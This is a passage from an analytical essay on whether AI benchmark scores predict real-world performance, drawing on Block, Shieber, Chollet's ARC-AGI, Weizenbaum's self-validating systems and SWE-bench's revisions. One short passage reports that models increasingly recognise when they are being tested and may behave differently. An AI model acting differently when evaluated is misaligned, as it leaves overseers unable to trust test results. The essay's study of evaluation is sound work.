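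A tiny improvement in an agent's results can remove the entire second penalty, which is for unevenness. Patel and colleagues measure unevenness by the interquartile range, the gap between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list of tasks, ranked by score. If every task is marked 1 or 0, that range is 1 for an agent that passes 74% of the tasks and 0 for one that passes 76%. They haven't settled the formula or its weights, so they could easily fix this, perhaps by applying the penalty only where tasks earn partial marks.

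One of the proposal's strengths is that it states in advance what would refute it. For instance, the concern is moot if benchmark and outside ranks correlate at 0.85 or more on most of the tests. Patel and colleagues also say that the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position. However, somebody still wrote the hidden tasks, and a program or model scored them. A ranking that holds from chillers to pumps has passed a harder test than most leaderboards face, but no maintenance engineer has yet had to rely on the agent's advice.

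### Where the gaps come from

A study can show what caused a gap if it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The Oxford study did this best. It used the same models and cases with and without a human user, so the drop of about 60 points in naming a condition came from the interaction between users and models. The patients aren't to blame for the drop, because a product for the public has to work with people who leave things out.

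The difference between 79% and 25% inside OpenAI comes mostly from the mix of tasks, since the same staff were using the same company's agents. It also reflects a weakness of the models, because somebody has to write the serving code. METR's test-design task and Epoch's work tasks show the models' own shortfalls most clearly, because experts judged the finished work directly and found it inadequate, without a user's confusion affecting the result. In Naam's comparison, the measure could account for much of the ratio, so it would be a mistake to quote 33 as the factor by which benchmarks exaggerate performance in real use.

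Benchmark scores may also fail to predict results in real use because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of this awareness.

Benchmark scores and results in real use have nevertheless moved in the same direction wherever anyone has measured both more than once. While METR's time horizons were doubling every few months, unassisted success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Developers who had been slower with AI in early 2025 were probably faster with it a year later. METR's ratings rose even on test design, where models are weakest. A large rise in benchmark scores is therefore a good reason for a company to retry work that an older model failed at.

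The company needs its own figures to estimate the size of the improvement. It could draw 100 tasks at random from last month's work, including those its staff would never have thought to delegate, and have the people who normally do that work judge the results. The margin of error would be up to about ten percentage points either way, which is wide but much narrower than the gap between 79% and 25%.

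## Open-ended use: whether any fixed list of tasks is enough

Suppose a benchmark of bug fixes satisfies all five premises, so that a company can trust a model's score as evidence of how well the model will handle the company's own bug reports. People also ask the same model about leases, lesson plans and rashes, and many claims about models cover all these uses. The transfer premise requires a target domain, but a claim that a model is "generally capable" doesn't specify one.

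### A museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can support a claim of general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world, but has a last door, labelled "Everything Else", that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues start from the premise that a benchmark needs a bounded task. In the 1980s researchers built shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation, and anyone could check whether such a test resembled the practical job. "Language understanding" has no such boundary, because understanding a sentence takes knowledge of the world, and that knowledge is unlimited. The makers of a general test have nothing to sample from systematically, so they use whatever is available. The makers of GLUE,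 a well-known set of English-language tasks, chose from 30 proposals by colleagues and rejected some over licences and file formats. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues conclude that a dataset built this way can't represent a general ability, however large it is.

They addressed claims of general ability within vision or language and set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their argument seems at least as strong against claims about everything a model might do.

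A finite sample can support a claim about an unlimited domain. People could type endlessly many sentences into a translation service, yet 1,000 sentences drawn at random from last month's requests would be a good guide to next month's. The sample works because the service has a record of what people typed, so each kind of sentence counts in proportion to its use. There is no such record for general ability. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tax questions and 50% of poems. Its overall rate is 82% if four in five requests are about tax and the rest are for poems, and 58% if those shares are reversed. Neither mix is the right one for measuring general ability. A fixed list of tasks is therefore not enough, more because nobody knows how to weight the tasks than because their number is unlimited.

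### Whether many narrow tests add up

One reply is that nobody has to rely on a single dataset. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, much as employers draw broad conclusions from a school leaver's results in eight subjects. A model that does well on a hundred varied tests would be unlikely to do badly on the next one.

Raji and colleagues anticipated this reply and said that the cure for the museum "is not to add more rooms". They also cite Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, on the problem with averaging accuracy across tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding which mushrooms to eat may need 99%, so an average over both tasks is of little use to either person.

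Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on others to within a few points, which is evidence that results extend beyond the tests a model has taken. How far they extend depends on why the scores rise together, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists as an open question. If scores rise together only because developers work on each tested domain separately, even a hundred good scores are weak evidence of ability in a domain that developers neglected.

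Epoch AI has some evidence that models also improve in neglected domains. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, a test of building large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure about tasks further from the training data, including those that are hard to check.

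That uncertainty limits the reply, because nearly all benchmark tasks can be written down in full, finished in a limited time, and marked by a person or program. Many tests together can support a broad claim about tasks with these features. They support a claim about other tasks only if the features don't affect how well a model does, and METR's results on designing new tests suggest that they do.

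### A machine with a stored reply for everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described an imaginary machine that could pass any test of limited length. His target was the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. The machine works like this:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so programmers could in principle list them all.
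2. The programmers keep every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible throughout.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and sends the next line.
4. After each new message, the machine searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence that he can play chess.

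Block's machine is a harder case than Kevin, who sorted Ming vases from memory. A new vase would expose Kevin, but the machine's table already covers every question the judge could ask. Harding and Sharadin's check, which alters the input and looks for a suitable change in the output, wouldn't expose the machine either. If the judge asks for 24 + 34 instead of 23 + 34, the machine looks up a different line. A system can therefore pass a finite test without having the ability being tested, even if the questions are secret and the answers are perfect.

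Some philosophers doubt that the machine would be unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines software that automatically converts a program modelling a human mind into a giant table, so nobody composes the replies in advance. He argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. If he is right, the example no longer shows that an unintelligent machine could pass. Either way, a sceptic about benchmark scores has to ask whether a real model could work like this.

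### How big the table would be

Block considers the objection that his machine would be too large to build. On a rough estimate, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test might contain 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair answer for his purpose, but it gives no reason to suspect that an actual computer works this way.

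The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a physical lookup machine could keep talking. He assumes 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, or about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of conversations by about 100,000. Ignoring the time that signals need to cross the machine, the limit is

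seconds of conversation = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7.

Shieber generously assumes that the machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space vastly smaller than an atom. He also limits the machine's size, because a signal travelling at the speed of light has to reach the stored reply in time. Such a machine would run out of storage after about 27 seconds of conversation. A machine with a radius of a mile and a more realistic storage density would run out in less than six seconds.

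The same formula applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has room for a complete table covering less than three seconds of conversation. If it talks sensibly for an hour, it must be doing something other than looking up replies in such a table. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports that many critics of such thought experiments have concluded that, to explain how a compact program could pass, we would have to suppose that it represents concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but declines to say whether it settles what has a mind.

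A complete table for a fixed public benchmark of 500 items, however, needs only 500 rows, so the size of the table would not stop a model from storing every answer. A model could also combine a partial table with shortcuts, and Block suggests a hybrid of stored conversations and simple tricks. The realistic worry is therefore that a model remembers common questions and answers many of the others with rules that happen to work on the test.

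### What unseen questions rule out

Drawing questions at random and keeping them secret removes much of that worry. An earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), compares the method to throwing darts at a board to find out how much of it is red. Suppose a machine can answer at most half of all possible questions, and the pass mark is 75%. If the judge draws k questions at random, the machine's chance of passing by luck is less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and less than 1 in 100 million for 300.

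A table that covers only a small share of the possible questions would almost certainly fail such a test, and a complete table wouldn't fit in the universe. Good results on random unseen questions are therefore strong evidence that a model is working its answers out, though they don't show how. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and says that some other argument against the Turing Test might succeed.

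The calculation also applies only to the pool the judge draws from. Private and dated test sets keep particular questions out of a model's training data, but a developer can still train the model on other questions of the same kind.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed measuring a system's ability to learn instead of the skills it already has. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks. The measure must account for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has seen before. If two people become equally good at a card game, one after three rounds and the other after 3,000, the first did better by this measure. Block's machine would get no credit, since its programmers supplied all its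 skill in advance.

Chollet put the idea into practice with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

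Both versions kept their official test puzzles secret, but the format was public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how a developer could exploit this. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of puzzles, little in the secret ones would be new to the model.

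The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC material, but not that it had been trained on millions of invented puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner.

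### ARC-AGI-3 and its results

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but no instructions. It has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games to show the format and 110 private ones, which the foundation deliberately made different from the public set. A player's score on each completed level is

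level score = (human actions / player's actions)²,

where the human figure comes from a middling player among those who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap keeps one very quick level from distorting the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

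The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this isn't an average person's score. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 100%.

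These near-perfect scores depend on a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. At a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

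The higher scores seem fairer to the model, since a person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The settings are also general features, unlike a harness that engineers tailor to particular games. In the foundation's trials, one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

ARC-AGI-3 is still a fixed list in the sense that Astra's score comes from 55 of the private games. But a model has to learn each game's rules during the test, which a list of questions usually doesn't require. A high score is therefore better evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks than a high score on familiar ones would be.

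Astra's result remains evidence about small, predictable games with a definite way to win. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize also describes the format as tightly bounded and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Chollet's definition already allows for this limit because it measures efficiency over a scope of tasks, which someone has to choose. Raji and colleagues' problem therefore applies to the choice of scope too. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, for example, has models play a long campaign-style board game repeatedly. In August, before Astra's result, Epoch AI reported that models had improved little, if at all, with practice.

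### Problems without an answer key

Another way to go beyond a prepared test is to give a model unsolved mathematics problems. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

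A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found, and Block's programmers couldn't have put it in their table. The main exception would be a solution in an old paper that everyone had overlooked. There is also no answer key that could be wrong, because a proof's validity depends on its own steps. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). People still have to confirm that the code states the original problem correctly, but that is much less work than checking a long argument. The results therefore show that the model can do mathematics beyond anything in a test set with known answers.

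These figures don't give a success rate for ordinary work. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the 372 include problems on which the model only made progress, and the 4,000 are not a sample of what people ask models to do. Most are presumably far harder than a typical request, so 9.3% would be much too low for a student's calculus exercises. It might be too high for other work, such as calming an angry customer, because that task, unlike a mathematical problem, has no exact statement and no proof that others can check.

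Failures also did little harm to OpenAI, which could set aside about 3,600 unsuccessful attempts and publish the rest. An office that received 100 reports, nine of them good, would have to read all 100 to find the nine. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were also uneven across tasks. It solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks, yet it did badly on ARC-AGI-3's games until OpenAI changed the two settings.

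### "Can it ever?" and "how often?"

Epoch AI's list contains both kinds of question, and they need different evidence. One confirmed case is enough to answer yes to "Can AI come up with 'new ideas'?", because the question is whether AI ever does so. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of unsolved problems chosen because they have a reasonable chance of requiring a new idea. The set doesn't need to represent mathematics as a whole, so its makers can pick the most revealing problems they know, and they can examine any solution closely.

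The question "Can AI do my job?" is mostly about how often AI succeeds, because a job consists of many tasks and an employer needs nearly all of them done properly. Epoch AI points to the Remote Labor Index, which takes real projects from freelancing sites and has people compare the AI's work with a human's. Epoch AI also mentions Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and expects more such case studies. If the café does well, it will show that an agent can run one, but not how often agents would succeed at it.

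Failures can't settle the first kind of question the way a success can. The rule of three applies to successes as well as failures, so a model that never succeeds in a few hundred tries may still succeed occasionally. A better harness or more reasoning time may also turn failure into success, as it did for Sol. Epoch AI adds that tests run before release can't set an upper limit on what a model can do if it improves with practice. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because even a single success may be unacceptable.

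A fixed list of tasks can show how often a model succeeds if the list is a representative sample of a defined set of tasks. A company can estimate this way how often a model correctly resolves its customers' complaints. The method doesn't work for all possible tasks, because no one can say what a representative sample of them would be.

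## Weizenbaum on self-validating systems

When no representative sample of tasks exists, someone has to choose the tasks, sometimes the company whose model is being tested. That company may also write the grader, run the test and announce the result. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1975), MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how people who make all the rules of a system can go on believing in it whatever happens. He was writing about programmers and science in general, before tests of language models existed, so applying his argument to those tests takes some extra steps.

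Weizenbaum was best known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. The essay came out in the magazine *Partisan Review*. According to the magazine's notes on contributors (*Notes*, 1975), his interest in the social effects of technology began when he discovered that some psychiatrists took ELIZA seriously. Weizenbaum (1976) reused the essay as a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

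### A world with one lawgiver

An abstract machine exists only as an idea, so unlike an engine, it doesn't have to obey the laws of physics. Weizenbaum's example is a machine whose signals travel faster than light. Nobody can build it, but a programmer can simulate it. The computer running the simulation is a physical object, but its physics matters no more to the simulated world than how tightly a player grips a bishop matters to a game of chess.

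Weizenbaum mainly compares programming to chess, because the board, pieces and rules form a world separate from every other. A player who makes a bad move can't blame the outside world. According to Weizenbaum, a programmer is in the same position. If the program fails, the fault lies in something the programmer wrote or in a manual he misread. He can create a world without gravity, or an economy in which prices rise as goods become plentiful, and nothing outside the computer can prove him wrong. An engineer has to work within the laws of nature. When a device fails, the engineer may not know whether the design contains a mistake or the whole idea is physically impossible, and has to ask colleagues or consult books.

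This is true of how a program behaves but not of whether it is useful. A payroll program can run exactly as its author intended and still underpay everyone because the tax rates have changed.

Weizenbaum contrasts the professional programmer, who wants to solve somebody's problem, with the "compulsive" programmer, who mainly wants to interact with the computer. The professional forms careful hypotheses about what went wrong and designs experiments to test them. The compulsive programmer works for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch on huge systems with vague goals, and often abandons a project when it requires knowledge from outside computing. Weizenbaum's closest parallel is the compulsive gambler, for whom playing matters more than winning.

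### Three ways to survive a contrary fact

Weizenbaum's gambler believes that he will win if he carries a rabbit's foot and doesn't cross his legs at the table. Neither affects the dice, so he often loses, but he keeps believing. To explain why, Weizenbaum borrows three devices from *Personal Knowledge*, a book by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Circularity means explaining a failure of one belief by appealing to another belief in the same belief system. A gambler who loses despite his rabbit's foot says it was because he forgot to tie his shoelace. A programmer whose system fails blames a small technical slip and sees no need to ask whether the whole approach was wrong. This works best when believers face objections one at a time, because each objection they explain away looks like another test the belief system has passed.

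Self-expansion means adding a new rule for each awkward case. The gambler decides that his charm works only on Thursdays, and the programmer writes a special subprogram. Weizenbaum calls such an addition an epicycle, after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to keep the Earth at the centre. Since there is no limit to the number of epicycles, the system can accommodate any failure.

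The third device, suppressed nucleation, is named after the way a crystal starts to grow once enough molecules have gathered. A rival idea similarly needs many supporting cases before it looks credible, but the believer dismisses each case separately. Suppose the gambler wins 49 of 100 even-money bets with his charm and 49 of 100 without it. These results suggest that the charm does nothing, but he never considers them together because he has a separate explanation for every loss. Likewise, the programmer may be struggling with a mathematical or linguistic problem that others have already analysed, but he answers each symptom with another trick instead of reading their work.

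Weizenbaum's name for a system of thought with these defences is "self-validating": its own rules let believers absorb any contrary fact.

### Searching under one's own lamp

Weizenbaum retells a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost. The drunk tells a policeman that he lost them somewhere in the dark, but the light is better under the lamppost. Weizenbaum thinks science works this way, and that blaming it for this is useless because people can only find things where there is light. He asks scientists to care about the size of the lit area and to remember the darkness around it.

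Weizenbaum's example of someone who forgot this is Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. Simon suggested that an ant is simple and that its winding path looks complicated mainly because the ground is complicated. He then replaced "ant" with "man" and said he believed the hypothesis even for the whole man. The evidence he offered, which Weizenbaum quotes, came largely from psychology laboratories and included studies of how people memorise things, process images and solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Weizenbaum objects that a claim about the whole person should also be tested against evidence about grief or religious experience, which are hard to study in a laboratory. He concludes that Simon and his colleagues had no chance of ever finding the hypothesis false.

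That conclusion is too strong. Simon's choice of tasks limited what he could learn, but it didn't guarantee the answer. His puzzle-solvers might have behaved in ways that no simple theory could describe, and then his own evidence would have counted against him.

Finally, Weizenbaum says that such narrow vision can't last without successes to sustain it, and that science supplies them by giving people power over nature. But he warns that the rules of an abstract system may still "fail catastrophically" when people apply them in earnest.

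### A developer that writes its own test

Suppose a developer writes 500 coding tasks and a grader, runs its own model and announces a score of 80%. The model passed 400 tasks under the developer's rules and, just as in chess, nothing that happens elsewhere can make that false. The claim that the model can fix customers' bugs is more like the payroll program, because it depends on facts the developer doesn't control.

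The developer also chooses the standard for success. In a 1983 review for The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum asked whether a Japanese plan for intelligent computers was ambitious. He thought little remained to be done if the plan was judged by the standard that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had apparently held 25 years earlier, but he thought full success very unlikely if "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings. A developer makes the same kind of choice when it calls its 500 tasks "software engineering".

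A developer that writes its own benchmark can't simply decree that its model passes, because once it has fixed the tasks and built a fair grader, the model may still fail. Weizenbaum's programmer is in a similar position. He makes every rule, but he keeps finding his own mistakes when he runs his programs.

A developer that picks the tests after seeing the scores comes much closer to decreeing the result. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any of 20 unrelated benchmarks. One developer's model then has a better than 99% chance of winning at least five. The developer can publish only those five, and readers will see its model win every time, even though every score is genuine and the grader may be perfect. Training a model for the kind of test it will face also gives the developer some control over the result, though the training still has to work.

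Polanyi's three devices describe how the developer might then defend the score. Customers complain that the model fixes only half of their bugs, and the developer replies that they must be prompting it badly, because it scored 80%. When somebody asks how the developer knows that the benchmark is sound, the developer answers that its best models get the highest scores. This is circularity, because the developer is defending the benchmark by citing the quality of its models, which it judges by their benchmark scores.

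If the complaints come mostly from companies with old code, the developer may say that the score applies only to recent code, and later add that it applies only to small projects. Such limits can be correct, and stating them honestly improves the claim. They become epicycles if the developer adds them only after each failure while still advertising that the model does a programmer's bug fixing.

Support staff may close every complaint as a separate case, so nobody asks whether the complaints have a common cause, such as a benchmark drawn from too few projects. The company could easily find out by recording which requests succeed and comparing projects that resemble the benchmark with those that don't. Suppressed nucleation may therefore describe a particular company, but not the field, because researchers outside the company have already named the rival explanations, including contamination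 and training on the test task, and measured their effects.

Weizenbaum's story of the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there applies most directly to benchmarks. Developers prefer tasks that a program can mark, and Weizenbaum conceded that there is nothing wrong with starting there. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, tried to restate the book's good points more calmly in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). His first point is that a field's methods capture only one aspect of what it studies. For a benchmark, the problem begins when its makers name the score after the whole ability.

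### Two abandoned versions of SWE-bench

OpenAI didn't write SWE-bench, but it helped filter the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and used the result to report its own models' progress. In 2026 it stopped using that version and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. These changes could be epicycles, adjustments that preserve a system despite contrary evidence, or they could show that people will abandon a benchmark when the facts count against it.

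These revisions can reasonably be called epicycles. SWE-bench Verified was already a repair of the original. All three versions took their tasks from the history of real projects and graded each new patch with tests written for someone else's patch. Each time a version failed, OpenAI blamed its tasks, much as Weizenbaum's programmer treats each failure as a local mistake. The next version kept the same basic method, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro then found many of the same faults.

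But the gambler adds rules to keep his belief, while OpenAI publicly gave up two benchmarks. A gambler who announced that the rabbit's foot didn't work, and advised others to stop carrying one, would have left the self-validating system. OpenAI had a motive for the second withdrawal, since its own coding agent had scored poorly on SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders could check its evidence in the public tasks.

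But most of that evidence came from inside the benchmark. Finding a mismatch between a task and its test is like finding a bug in a program. Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer is usually a superb technician who finds plenty of bugs, but finding them doesn't bring him into contact with the outside world. METR's reviews did connect SWE-bench to the outside world, because maintainers judged the patches by a standard they hadn't made up for the benchmark. Cognition's FrontierCode changes the method as well as the tasks, since it assesses whether a maintainer would accept the patch.

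So the record refutes the criticism that no fact could lead people to abandon these benchmarks. It better supports a narrower criticism, that people corrected the tasks several times before they changed the grading method. Benchmark makers could reduce the doubt by stating in advance which findings would lead them to withdraw a new benchmark, as Patel and colleagues did for their proposal about rankings.

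### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had dismissed his positions as "new left" ideology. Two days later, McCarthy (1976) responded in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* with a list of questions and an offer to debate them at MIT.

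McCarthy asked whether compulsive programmers exist "in a significant sense", and invited Weizenbaum to name one or two, or at least to say how many worked in two MIT laboratories. Weizenbaum had asserted in his essay that people at computer centres all over the world would recognise the portrait, but he gave no figures. In a later review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy added that Weizenbaum confused hackers with researchers, who only partly overlap. This is a little unfair to Weizenbaum, who wrote that not all hackers are compulsive and credited them with much of the best software of the time. But McCarthy was right to ask for evidence. Similarly, anyone who accuses a benchmark's makers of running a self-validating system has to show that they do explain failures away, not just that they could.

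McCarthy also thought that Weizenbaum had picked the wrong target. If a program gives wrong answers because somebody put wrong assumptions into it, McCarthy wants to criticise the assumptions rather than rationality. Assumptions are usually the best place to begin with benchmarks too, since a wrong answer key can be corrected without a theory of its author's mind. The programmers who vetted SWE-bench Verified missed serious flaws, which careful people can do without being compulsive. Polanyi's devices are more useful for explaining why people sometimes keep a wrong assumption after they have seen the evidence against it.

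Another of McCarthy's questions shows a weakness in the lamppost comparison. In his book, Weizenbaum accepted the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on language but dismissed a rival approach, based on computer programs, as at best a drunkard's search. McCarthy asked what made one acceptable and the other not. Weizenbaum himself held that all scientists search where they have light, so the comparison alone can't separate good research from bad. A critic has to name what the search misses so that others can investigate it. For a coding benchmark, that might be vague bug reports or a colleague's review.

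Weizenbaum replied that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, and that science gives people an impoverished view only when they treat it as the only legitimate one. He challenged McCarthy's view that science is the main source of knowledge by asking how McCarthy knew that his children were his own. McCarthy admitted that he had misstated his view and narrowed it to say that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge, though he wasn't satisfied with that wording either. These two positions are not far apart. Weizenbaum's version would only require people to treat a benchmark score as one source of evidence among several, which is much easier to defend than the claim that benchmarks are a closed system.

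Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) was still unworried. He wrote that someone might trust a program too much, but that such errors of overconfidence get "rudely corrected". The gambler is a counterexample, because he keeps his belief however often he loses. For a failure to correct overconfidence, people also have to notice it, which the developers in METR's first trial did not, and connect it with the belief that caused it.

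### Letting an opponent choose the task

McCarthy's later review contains a better answer to the problem of the single lawgiver. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that philosophers who doubt that machines can think should devise the easiest task they believe computers can't do. The person who sets such a test has no stake in the machine's success. Developers can also set such tests for their own models, as Google's researchers did when they collected easy questions that leading models sometimes got wrong.

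The Turing Test may have started in a similar way. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), Alan Turing was at first content to use chess as a test of machine intelligence. Two critics, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi (whose three devices Weizenbaum later borrowed), objected that chess was bound by rules, and they demanded mastery of human language instead. On this reading, when Turing proposed a typed conversation in 1950, he let his opponents choose which ability to test.

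Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum then changed how people understood Turing's test. In a 1962 article on how to make a computer appear intelligent, Weizenbaum described anyone who writes such a program as setting out to fool observers. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his measure of success, which is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by how long they stay fooled. A program that fools 60% of people for five minutes would score the same as one that fools 20% for fifteen. In 1966 Weizenbaum called his ELIZA experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". From the early 1990s, an annual contest with a prize in Turing's name attracted similar chatbots, and one called PC Therapist won the first three times.

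Gonçalves traces six common criticisms of the Turing Test largely to this reinterpretation, including that the test encourages deception and is a poor benchmark. He says Turing intended it as a thought experiment and excluded machines built specifically to pass it. In 1951 Turing warned that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it took a form planned in advance, and called this "a gross form of cheating". Few of today's developers could meet Turing's condition on public benchmarks, since they commonly tune their models against the tests they report.

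Gonçalves makes a good case that the contests owed more to ELIZA than to Turing. Tracing the criticisms mainly to Weizenbaum is less convincing, because Turing predicted in his paper that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Readers could have taken that prediction for a benchmark without Weizenbaum's influence.

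Critics of AI can also reason within a closed system. Gonçalves describes the "AI effect", in which people say that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it never did. In *Weizenbaum book* (1976), a message containing his review for the *New York Times*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg made a related complaint about Weizenbaum himself. He said Weizenbaum prophesied that computers will never match human creative imagination to any significant degree. Lederberg considered this beyond scientific criticism without tangible advances, which he didn't expect soon. Such advances have now come in mathematics, where OpenAI's unreleased model has solved open problems. Someone who accepted the prophecy now has to say either that it was wrong or that those proofs took no imagination, and the second answer needs a better reason than the fact that a computer produced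 them.

### An argument against all of science

Weizenbaum agrees with Polanyi that scientists protect their theories with the same devices that gamblers and astrologers use. This makes his argument very broad but also weaker, because a defence that people use for both true and false beliefs doesn't show that a belief is false. A developer that blames a low score on a faulty test may be making excuses, but the test may really be faulty, as when OSWorld's outdated checks made an agent look worse than it was.

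In astronomy, this kind of defense has proved right in one case and wrong in another. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws predicted, and astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This resembles one of the gambler's excuses, but their calculations also gave the planet's position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to it. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the motion without it.

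A system is therefore no longer fully self-validating once its believers make predictions that other people can check and that could easily fail. Weizenbaum's own essay supports this reply. He describes the professional gambler as an applied statistician who calculates odds and can predict a year's income almost with certainty. With a 55% chance of winning each of 1,000 equal, even-money bets, such a player has about a 99.9% chance of finishing ahead. The professional and the compulsive gambler both have elaborate theories and both lose on many evenings, but a losing year would cast serious doubt only on the professional's theory.

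Lederberg disliked much of the book but came to a similar view of complex programs. He wrote that people shouldn't trust them merely because the designers believe they planned well, and that each program is an experiment that only experience can validate. The developer with the 80% score could act on this by predicting that its model will pass between 75% and 85% of 500 new tasks that outsiders will collect next month by the same method. A result of 60% would count against the developer's claim, and it couldn't honestly blame the customers' prompts if it had agreed to the harness beforehand.

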